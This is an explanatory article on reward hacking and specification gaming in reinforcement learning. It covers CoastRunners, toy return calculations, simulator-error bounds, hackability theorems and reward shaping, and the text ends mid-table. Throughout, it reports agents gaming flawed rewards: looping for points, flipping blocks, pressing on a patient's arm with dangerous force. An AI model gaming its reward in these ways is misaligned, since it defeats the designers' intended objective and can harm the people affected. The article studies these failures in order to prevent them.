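# Holes and unstated assumptions in reward functions and simulated environments

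## What a training environment specifies and what it leaves unsaid

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number that rates the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make higher-rated actions more likely. Researchers have used it to train systems that play Go and poker or control robots, and more recently to improve large language models at mathematics and coding.

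The method needs a task that a computer can run many times and a rule for scoring the attempts, but no worked examples of good behaviour. Somebody has to write both the task and the rule. Training uses only what is written, so whatever that person gets wrong or leaves out becomes part of the task. The system can then earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted, which is called reward hacking or specification gaming. The mistakes behind it may lie in the scoring rule, in the simulated world, or in how the two fit together.

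### The parts of a training task

In a simple example, a robot arm has to move parts from a table into a bin. The *state* at any moment consists of every joint angle, every velocity and the position of every part. The program receives an *observation*, which may contain less than the state (a camera image does not show what lies behind the gripper), and uses it to pick an *action*, such as a set of motor voltages. A *transition rule*, which in a simulator is code, then determines the next state or, where chance plays a role, the probability of each possible next state. With each new state, the *reward function* computes a *reward*, which is a single number. A natural choice here is one point for each part that lands in the bin. Designers who would rather count damage or expense write a cost function instead, which training minimises.

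The environment also specifies how each attempt, called an *episode*, starts and ends. The *starting states* determine where the parts lie when the arm begins to move, and the *ending rules* stop the episode after a set time, when the table is empty, or when the arm hits something.

Training produces a *policy*, the rule that chooses an action from what the system observes. The usual measure for comparing policies is their *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value, and at γ = 0.999 about 90 per cent. As a rule of thumb, rewards much further off than 1/(1 − γ) steps hardly matter. This horizon is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

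Everything here except the policy belongs to the *environment definition*, which specifies the training task. It includes the world's dynamics, the observations and actions, the reward, the starting states, the ending rules and the discount factor γ. Programmers tend to set γ among the learning algorithm's options, separately from the simulator's code, and often choose it to keep training stable. But γ also affects which policy is best, so the task is incomplete until γ has a value.

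The *intended objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The written reward is nearly always a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the intended objective. A reward of one point per part in the bin doesn't measure whether the part arrives in one piece. It also relies on parts staying in the bin, which is an *unstated assumption*, a condition that the designer counted on but neither wrote down nor enforced. If the arm can tip the bin over and refill it, the same part earns a point twice. Tipping the bin is a *hole*, a behavior that the environment definition permits and scores well even though it defeats the intended objective.

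### The CoastRunners boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a December 2016 OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, made public one of the best-known holes. OpenAI was using Universe, its software for training and measuring AI agents, to train agents on games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Most players take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

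The trained agent turned in a large circle in an isolated lagoon instead of finishing the race, timing each pass to knock over three targets just as they repopulated. The boat kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored higher than was possible by completing the course normally, and on average about 20 per cent higher than human players.

The score relied on an unstated assumption that collecting points would carry a boat towards the finishing line. The assumption was false on this course because targets reappear and three of them are close enough together to circle. Circling was therefore the better policy under the score as written, and a stronger learning algorithm would not have helped. The scoring code did not malfunction, and the score was adequate for people, who know before they start that the point of a race is to finish it.

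Clark and Amodei's proposed remedies all concern where the reward comes from. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course. People could rate its episodes, and Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish. But they recognized that an agent trained only on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant when the stakes are higher.

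The designers could also have kept the reward and changed the lagoon. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) say the agent probably would not have gone in circles if the targets had stood in slightly different places or the course had had no lagoon. They conclude that nobody can judge the reward function without considering the whole environment.

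### The same hole in numbers

A toy example with invented figures shows how the values of finishing and looping depend on the discount factor γ. Suppose a boat needs 50 steps to reach the finishing line, where it earns a reward of 100 and the episode ends. Alternatively, it can circle a lagoon forever, earning a reward of 3 at the end of each 6-step loop. Finishing is then worth 100γ⁵⁰, while looping forever is worth 3γ⁶ + 3γ¹² + 3γ¹⁸ + …, a geometric series that sums to 3γ⁶/(1 − γ⁶).

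| Discount factor γ | Return from finishing | Return from looping for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5 | 48.3 |
| 0.9931 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| 0.999 | 95.1 | 498 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy finishes the race. At 0.999, looping is worth more than five times as much as finishing, and the best policy switches from one to the other at about 0.9931. The reward function and the boat's world are the same in every row. A designer who tested the task at 0.99 would see boats finish the race, and might then raise the discount factor because far-sighted policies play better. If the new value were above 0.9931, looping would become the best policy even though the game hadn't changed.

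There are several ways to close the hole at a discount factor of 0.999. If targets stay down once hit, the loop yields its reward of 3 only once, and finishing is easily the better choice with no change to the reward function. If the targets must come back, a reward above about 524 for finishing makes it worth more than looping.

A time limit does not work as a third repair. Suppose that every episode stops after 200 steps. Pure looping now yields about 89.5, less than the 95.1 for finishing at once. But suppose also that the boat can leave the lagoon at any time, the line is 50 steps away, and the policy can observe the clock. The boat can then get about 151 by looping for 150 steps and crossing the line on the last step of the episode. It now finishes every race, but as late as the rules allow, so a designer who checks only whether boats finish would think the hole was closed.

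The toy is kinder than the original in one respect, because it pays for finishing at all. OpenAI's post mentions no such payment.

### Flawed rewards and loose worlds

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is flawed, so the agent can score points within the rules while missing the underlying goal. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but a glitch, an omission or an unforeseen interaction in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. The first problem usually requires a new reward, and the second requires a bug fix or code that enforces a constraint the designers had left implicit. On this account, designers leave constraints implicit because they imagine a learner that approaches the task roughly as a person would. People bring common sense and physical intuition to a game and respect limits that aren't in the code,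 whereas a trained policy is bound only by the limits in the implementation.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) reach a similar view by considering simulator bugs in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post. They put less weight on the bug than on the designer's false belief about the simulated physics, and say most such beliefs concern "details that simply never occurred to the designer". They therefore use "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward design.

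Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary between their groups is "necessarily fuzzy". The definition of return explains why. The expected return of a policy π is

J(π) = E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …],

where rₖ is the reward after k steps and E is an average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. The reward function supplies the r terms. The transition rule, the starting states and the ending rules determine which episodes occur and how often, and so they supply the average. A change to either side can reorder the policies. Three points for a target is a sound incentive in a world where targets stay down and a trap in a world where they return, so it makes little sense to call a reward function correct without naming the world that goes with it.

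Designers can often fix the same hole in either the environment or the reward function. When agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek ran off across an arena that had no edge, the researchers added both walls and a penalty for straying. Dharna and colleagues remark that they could have filed the case under either heading.

The distinction is still useful when a simulator stands in for a real machine. A policy's exploit of a flawed reward can still work on the machine, since an arm that has learned to tip out and refill a simulated bin may well be able to do it with a real one. Exploits of faulty simulated physics usually fail outside the simulator, and that failure contributes to the *reality gap*, the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and in the real system. By this test, the hole in CoastRunners was in the reward, because the agent had to perform in the game itself,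 where circling in the lagoon worked exactly as it had in training.

Safety engineering has terms for the gap between the task as written and the task people wanted. A *safety requirement* is a testable statement of what a system must or must not do, which engineers derive from a hazard and can trace to evidence. *Verification* checks that a system meets its specification. *Validation* checks that the specification captures what people wanted. Tedrake's lecture slides, *Deployable Robotics (Part II)*, describe validation as confirming that a system that satisfies its requirements also achieves the intended results. If the specification for CoastRunners was a high score, the circling boat passes verification but fails validation. A rising reward curve, the usual sign that training is going well, is relevant only to verification.

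### Where the known cases come from

For a long time researchers passed such stories on by word of mouth. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) produced the first published collection they knew of, drawn from work on evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by variation and selection. The team sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. In April of the same year Krakovna (2018) began a running list for AI in general, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Krakovna merged several older lists, took new entries through a public form and aimed to include clear hacks rather than merely poor solutions. By April 2020 the list held around 60 examples. *AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, adds 26 accounts, 16 of them newly documented and told by the researchers involved.

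These collections are good evidence that holes exist and take many forms, but they cannot be used to estimate how often training goes wrong. Contributors sent in what had surprised them, editors kept the most striking examples, and nobody recorded the runs in which nothing odd happened. Some surprising results also go unreported because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, researchers tend to treat them as obstacles, fix the bug and move on. The FDA, the American drug regulator, has the same difficulty with its database of reported side effects. It warns that the data cannot be used to calculate how often side effects occur, because it does not receive a report of every event, publicity influences what people report, and some reports are duplicates.

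Duplicates are easy to find here too. CoastRunners appears in the DeepMind post, in *AI Finds A Way*, and in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 65*, and details vary between retellings. Dharna and colleagues call it an Atari game, though OpenAI's post shows a web game. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward along the way that makes a goal easier to learn, whereas OpenAI describes them as the game's own score. The database's automatic classifier lists the risk as occurring after deployment, although the agent was an in-house experiment.

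Dharna and colleagues say that their accounts demonstrate that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". It may be, but 26 hand-picked cases cannot establish it. That would require applying the same check to a full set of training runs, including uneventful ones, and counting how many showed unexpected behaviour.

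## Why optimisation finds the mistakes

Holes are usually rare. Hardly any of the ways to drive the CoastRunners boat, for example, involve circling a lagoon to hit targets as they reappear. Training still tends to find holes, because it ranks policies by score and a hole raises the score. A milder form of the problem appears even without a hole, when a simulator makes only small random errors.

### The best score is usually too high

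Suppose a designer runs several policies in a simulator and keeps the one with the highest score. Every policy has a true value of 0, but the simulator adds an independent error to each score, drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Any single score is right on average, but the highest of 10 scores averages about 1.5, the highest of 100 about 2.5 and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. The chosen policy is no better than the others; it scored highest because it had the largest positive error, which tends to be larger when the designer tests more policies.

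*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several alternatives and choose the highest. Analysts who take the estimates at face value should expect the chosen alternative to turn out worse than its estimate.

Policies in the same simulator rarely have independent errors. If the simulated floor has too little friction, many sliding policies gain about the same amount, and an error that all policies share cannot change which one scores highest. When every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected best score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, the best of 1,000 averages about 1.0 instead of 3.2. But correlation also makes errors easier to reach. Most training algorithms improve a policy in small steps, so they can move towards an error only if neighbouring policies share some of it. For example, if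 a simulated foot gains a little energy whenever it scrapes the floor, a bit more scraping always earns a bit more reward.

A weak search reduces the overestimate. The best of 10 has less than half the error of the best of 1,000. But in practice some policies really are better than others, and a weak search finds fewer of the good ones. If true values also follow a standard normal distribution, independent of the errors, the best of 1,000 scores averages about 4.6 and that policy's true value averages about 2.3. Half the score is error, but the policy is still much better than a random pick. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, replaced some faulty simulation results but kept the finding that disappointment shrinks as the true values of the alternatives differ more.

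An inflated estimate and a bad choice are therefore separate problems. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, finds that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker wants to avoid. With normal errors, searching harder still improves the true value of the winner. Holes are worse because they produce rare but very large errors. Suppose that, in the last example, each policy also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using a hole, in which case it scores 10 but is worth −5.

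| Policies compared | Chance that the winner uses the hole | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −5.0 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them much. A designer who tries 100 policies will probably not find one that exploits the hole, but with 100 times as much computing power, the same designer will almost certainly select one that does.

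### How simulator errors grow with the horizon

Nobody knows the distribution of errors in a real simulator. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration, gives a limit that holds for every policy. It compares two environments, here the real one and a simulator, with the same states, actions, starting states and discount factor γ. The symbols are:

- J(π) is the expected return of policy π in the real environment, and Ĵ(π) is its expected return in the simulator, both with the first reward undiscounted.
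- ε is the largest difference between the two reward functions for any state and action.
- δ is the largest difference between the two transition rules for any state and action. The measure is total variation distance, the most by which the rules can disagree about the probability of any set of next states. It runs from 0 for identical rules to 1 for rules with no overlap.
- R is the largest possible reward in one step, and the smallest is 0.

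The lemma is then

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γδR/(1 − γ)².

The first term adds up the reward error over a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The second contains the horizon squared. At each step, the simulator has a chance of at most δ of sending the policy to a different state from the one it would have reached in reality. After that, the simulated and real episodes may have nothing in common, and their later rewards can differ by as much as R/(1 − γ). A longer horizon therefore increases both the number of steps at which the episodes can diverge and the amount by which their later rewards can differ.

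This version is too pessimistic because it keeps counting new separations after the episodes have already separated. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives a bound that cannot be improved and that grows less than proportionally with the transition error. With no reward error, the bound is γδR/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)). The table applies both versions to a simulator with δ = 0.01 and R = 1.

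| γ | Horizon in steps | Largest possible return | Simple bound on the error | Tight bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At γ = 0.999 the simple bound exceeds any possible return, so it is useless. Even the tight bound allows about nine-tenths of the largest possible return to be an artefact of the simulator.

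*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight bound to calculate the longest horizon a simulator can support. The simulator is allowed to rank some policies differently from reality, but never by more than a chosen amount in both environments. If that amount is 1 and rewards are between 0 and 1, a simulator with δ = 0.01 is safe up to a horizon of 11 steps. At δ = 0.0001, the safe horizon is 101 steps. Planning roughly ten times as far ahead therefore requires a simulator 100 times as accurate.

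These guarantees depend on the largest error over all states and actions. Developers usually train a simulator to reduce its average error on recorded data, which is a much weaker condition. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

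Suppose a simulator has 1,000 combinations of state and action and models 999 of them exactly. In the other one, a robot earns a reward of 1 for shoving a crate against a wall. The real crate breaks and the robot earns nothing more, but the simulated crate survives, so the robot can shove it again. If the recorded data cover all combinations equally, the average transition error is 0.001. At γ = 0.99, the policy that keeps shoving has a return of 100 in the simulator and 1 in reality.

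Dann and colleagues describe a policy's behaviour by its *occupancy measure*, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Each error should be weighted by how often the trained policy visits the combination of state and action where it occurs. The crate-shoving policy visits only the faulty combination. Data from an earlier policy give the wrong weights because training changes which combinations the policy visits. Dann and colleagues therefore propose training simulators against the policies that exploit them.

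### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Even a small error can put two policies in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when a proxy reward can avoid this entirely. They call a proxy *unhackable* if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. Formally, two reward functions with returns J₁ and J₂ are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

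J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, the reward functions are unhackable. One function may still rate two policies equally when the other prefers one of them, because a pair counts only if the functions rank its policies in opposite orders.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between. Leaving out one room can then at worst make the proxy score two outcomes equally when one is truly better.

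This second proxy fails when robots can choose at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic on 60 per cent of days and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic on 50 per cent of days and the kitchen every day. Their average proxy rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that something similar always happens in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if we consider the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random. The only exceptions are when one of the reward functions is *trivial*, meaning that every policy gets the same return, or when the two are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. Neither exception helps a designer much, because a trivial proxy gives training no reason to prefer any policy, and an equivalent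 one has to get every comparison between policies right.

The proof uses the fact that expected return is a sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by the policy's expected discounted visits there. If two non-trivial reward functions are not equivalent, some shift in the visits raises one sum and lowers the other, and the set of all stochastic policies includes two that differ by such a shift. The problem remains even among policies close to the best proxy return, or among nearly deterministic policies. On a finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable proxies do exist, provided the visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds this condition to the original theorem.

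That paper also extends the impossibility result from rewards to simulators. Unless a simulator's transition rule is trivial or equivalent to the real one in the same sense, some policy will do better than another in simulation but worse in reality. For simulators, restricting the comparison to a finite set of policies does not guarantee that such reversals can be avoided.

These theorems prove that a reversed pair exists among the policies, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one, or that the difference will be large enough to matter. In the cleaning robot example, the proxy for the attic and bedroom is hackable once random policies are allowed, yet a robot that maximises it still cleans both rooms every day and earns at least 2 of the 3 available points.

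Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training will rarely find. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition as too restrictive and argues that only a true reward below some threshold should count as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but uses it only to compare a reference policy with the best policy under the repaired proxy. Proving that the best policy is no worse than the reference policy then rules out hacking between them.

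### What happens to features the reward omits

Cleaning the attic takes nothing away from the kitchen, so the neglected kitchen merely stays dirty. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a worse case, in which the omitted features compete with the rewarded ones for limited resources. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. A constraint limits which combinations are feasible, so at some point one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, and a robot raises it as far as the constraint allows.

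If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise the proxy further by trading what remained of it for more of a rewarded attribute. This happens even if the robot has no preference against the omitted attributes, because it can use the resources that sustain them to increase the rewarded ones.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and take invented starting values of 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being.

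| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy raises utility during the first half of the process. After that, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls below its starting level, and nothing in the proxy shows when utility began to fall.

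The loss is modest here because the attributes can't fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under stronger assumptions, utility can fall below any chosen level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and any sufficiently large change to the world must be either infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to each attribute help to satisfy the second condition. The proxy must also stay fixed while the robot maximises it. The result doesn't apply if designers revise the proxy along the way or can make the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged.

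### Evidence on more capable agents

If stronger optimisation finds more holes, more capable agents should do worse on the true objective when the proxy is flawed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an early systematic test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built nine flawed proxies across four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained policies of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and measured both the proxy and the true reward. In some tasks they also varied training time, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations.

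Optimising the proxy lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the drop was sudden and came with a change in behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In one task, a policy controlled some of the cars merging onto a motorway. The true objective included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, slightly slowing the other traffic. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This kept the average speed high because more of the cars were on the motorway, but it left the passengers on the slip road stuck.

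A designer could not have identified most of these proxies as flawed by checking whether they tracked the true reward. Across 30 episodes from a given policy, proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even where hacking occurred. The correlation describes episodes the policy already produces, but training moves the policy towards episodes where the relationship may differ.

Greater capability sometimes raised both the proxy reward and the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while time went on.

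Pan and colleagues chose the proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine does not estimate how often real rewards fail. One of the five is also debatable. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counts as a failure because the true reward measured the patient's expected cost, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. A patient who cared more about safety than money might prefer the larger network.

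The more recent evidence concerns far more capable systems but does not measure a trend. Dharna and colleagues argue from case studies that foundation models, large networks trained on internet data, have not removed the older failures and can "supercharge" them. Their cases were hand-picked, so they cannot show whether strong models exploit holes more often than weaker ones. Answering that would require testing a range of current models in the same flawed environments, using a design like that of Pan and colleagues. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that the many known examples of agents exploiting flawed rewards have typically been harmless, if unintended.

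If circling the lagoon in CoastRunners earns more reward than finishing the race, training on that reward makes circling more likely, however well the model can explain the race. This is true even though capability might plausibly be expected to help, since a language model can usually explain that the point of a boat race is to finish it, which the CoastRunners agent had no means of learning from its score.

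## Mistakes in reward and cost functions

A reward function can fail in several ways, each needing a different repair. It may let a policy collect the same reward for partial progress repeatedly, measure the wrong quantity, or omit a cost term or give it the wrong weight. The rules for ending an episode can also act as unintended rewards.

### Intermediate rewards collected in a loop

Rewarding only the final result is often impractical. To win NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers use to test agents, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze and carry it back to the surface. Dharna and colleagues explain that agents win too rarely to learn from a reward for winning alone. Designers therefore add shaping rewards for partial progress. In NetHack they commonly use the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition,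 many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly instead of making progress towards the amulet.

In an older, classic case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their account of the first experiments. They rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent therefore circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres and collected a reward on the part of each lap that approached the goal.

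Agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge found a similar loop. In this benchmark, a separate agent controls each unit in a small battle, and the designers rewarded damage to an enemy's hit points or shields. But units of the Protoss race regenerate their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to kill these units, let the shields recover and damaged them again.

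In both cases the designers rewarded a change in one direction and attached no cost to the change back.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. The designer first chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. Each move from a state s to a next state s′ then earns an added reward of

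F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a row of four positions that leads to a goal, with no discounting (γ = 1). Each step along the row earns −1, and the last step into the goal earns 100. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step to the right along the row. With the bonus, a step to the right earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so riding back and forth earns 1 every two steps for as long as the episode lasts. In a long enough episode, this total exceeds any fixed reward for reaching the goal.

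The next version of the example replaces the bonus with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions. The table shows a ride from position 1 to position 3 and back, leaving out the ordinary cost of each step.

| Step | Bonus for moving right | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| 2 to 3 | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 3 − 6 = −3 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Whole loop | 6 | 0 |

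The shaping rewards sum to 0 around every closed loop, because each potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. The bicycle still receives the usual penalty for its four steps, so the loop is as unattractive as it was before the designer introduced the shaping rewards.

With discounting, add up the shaping rewards over T steps, from a starting state s₀ to a final state s_T, with the first reward undiscounted:

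[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The term γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on. If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the γᵀ term shrinks to 0 and only −Φ(s₀) remains. A policy can't affect its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Under discounting, a single loop no longer earns exactly 0 in shaping rewards, but looping still has no advantage over riding to the goal. Suppose a bicycle is 10 metres from the goal, with a potential of −10, and γ = 0.99. A 10-step loop back to the same spot earns (0.99¹⁰ − 1) × (−10), or about 0.96, and looping forever brings the total to 10. Riding to the goal, where the potential is 0, also earns 10 in shaping rewards, by any route and at any speed. Looping forever also misses whatever reward the task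 itself gives for arriving.

The cancellation fails if a programmer leaves out γ and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to a discounted task. At γ = 0.99, a policy that waits in a state with a potential of 100 should lose 1 per step, but without γ it loses nothing. The error adds a reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, which favours staying in states with high potential.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result by showing that potential-based rewards remain the only safe addition even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about the transition rule. It also recovers earlier extensions in which the potential depends on the action or the time step as well as the state.

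This kind of shaping in effect changes the estimates a learner starts with. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that follows each action. Wiewiora proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that a learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the shaping rewards.

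The theorem suggests a way to fix both loops. For the bicycle, the potential can be the negative of the distance to the goal, so that riding away subtracts the reward that riding closer added. For StarCraft, it can be the negative of the enemy's total hit points and shield points. Without discounting, removing 20 shield points then adds 20 to the reward, and letting them regenerate subtracts 20.

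### The limits of the shaping theorem

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies under the original written reward, which may be a poor proxy. If the original reward is the CoastRunners score, circling the lagoon remains the best policy after shaping. Shaping also doesn't protect a designer who treats damage in StarCraft as the task's reward rather than as an addition to a reward for winning.

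How episodes end also matters, because the sum above contains γᵀΦ(s_T), which does not vanish when an episode stops early. In Klassen's example the goal has a potential of 9, which does no harm because every episode ends there. But suppose the bicycle can also crash, and a crash ends the episode with the potential of the crash position. Crashing at position 4 then earns 9 more in shaping rewards than crashing at position 1, though both crashes earn the same reward in the original task. An agent that cannot yet reach the goal would have a reason to crash as close to it as possible. Setting the potential to 0 at every ending, which must include endings caused by a time limit, removes the difference.

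A third limit is that the theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same. Training may still take very long to find it, and a misleading potential can slow the search. Klassen points out that the ideal potential for a state is the best return obtainable from it, which would make learning easy. Designers seldom know that value, so they estimate it. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, and each move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the expected return from the agent's position.

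Some useful rewards do not fit the formula. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for each screen that differed enough from all those it had already seen. This reward depends on the agent's history, so no potential over the states of the game can reproduce it. The agent left the first room quickly, but then stayed in a part of the starting town where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

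### Measuring the wrong quantity

An agent can exploit a mistake in a reward function without repeating actions in a loop. In a stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a robot arm had to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's underside when the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block over, which is easier than picking it up and placing it.

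A reward based on one measurement treats all states with the same measurement alike. If the blocks are equally tall, the underside of the red block is as high when the block is flipped over as when it is stacked on the blue one. To tell these states apart, the reward needs more measurements. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. They add that it is easy to miss one of these criteria. Increasing the reward or setting a minimum height would not fix the mistake, and potential-based shaping would preserve it.

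Walking is harder to specify in a reward function than stacking. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested the rewards that come with HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot. On its walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. To check whether the odd solutions were due only to the training algorithm, the researchers scripted two policies. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained ones.

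This is strong evidence about the reward, because the scripted policies involved no learning. Whether an ugly gait counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. A designer who cares only about speed may accept flailing arms, but a robot that rocks in place has failed to walk or crawl.

### Omitted and badly weighted costs

A more dangerous example in the same paper comes from Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks, where a robot has to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. A policy trained on an automatically written reward scored well on the task's reference reward, yet at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Any penalty for force in the reference reward was too small to give this policy a bad score. The policy did score poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to represent human preferences.

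Most hand-written rewards are weighted sums, and the weights act as exchange rates between the terms. An omitted cost has a weight of 0, so a policy can incur any amount of it for the smallest gain in another term, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A cost with a small weight may also have no effect on behaviour, even if it looks like a safeguard in the code.

Suppose a robot gains 1 point per scratch and loses w points per newton of peak force. In this example, with invented figures, the robot completes 20 scratches in an episode if it presses gently, at 10 newtons. It slips less and completes 25 if it presses hard, at 200 newtons.

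| Weight w | Return from pressing gently | Return from pressing hard | Return from doing nothing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
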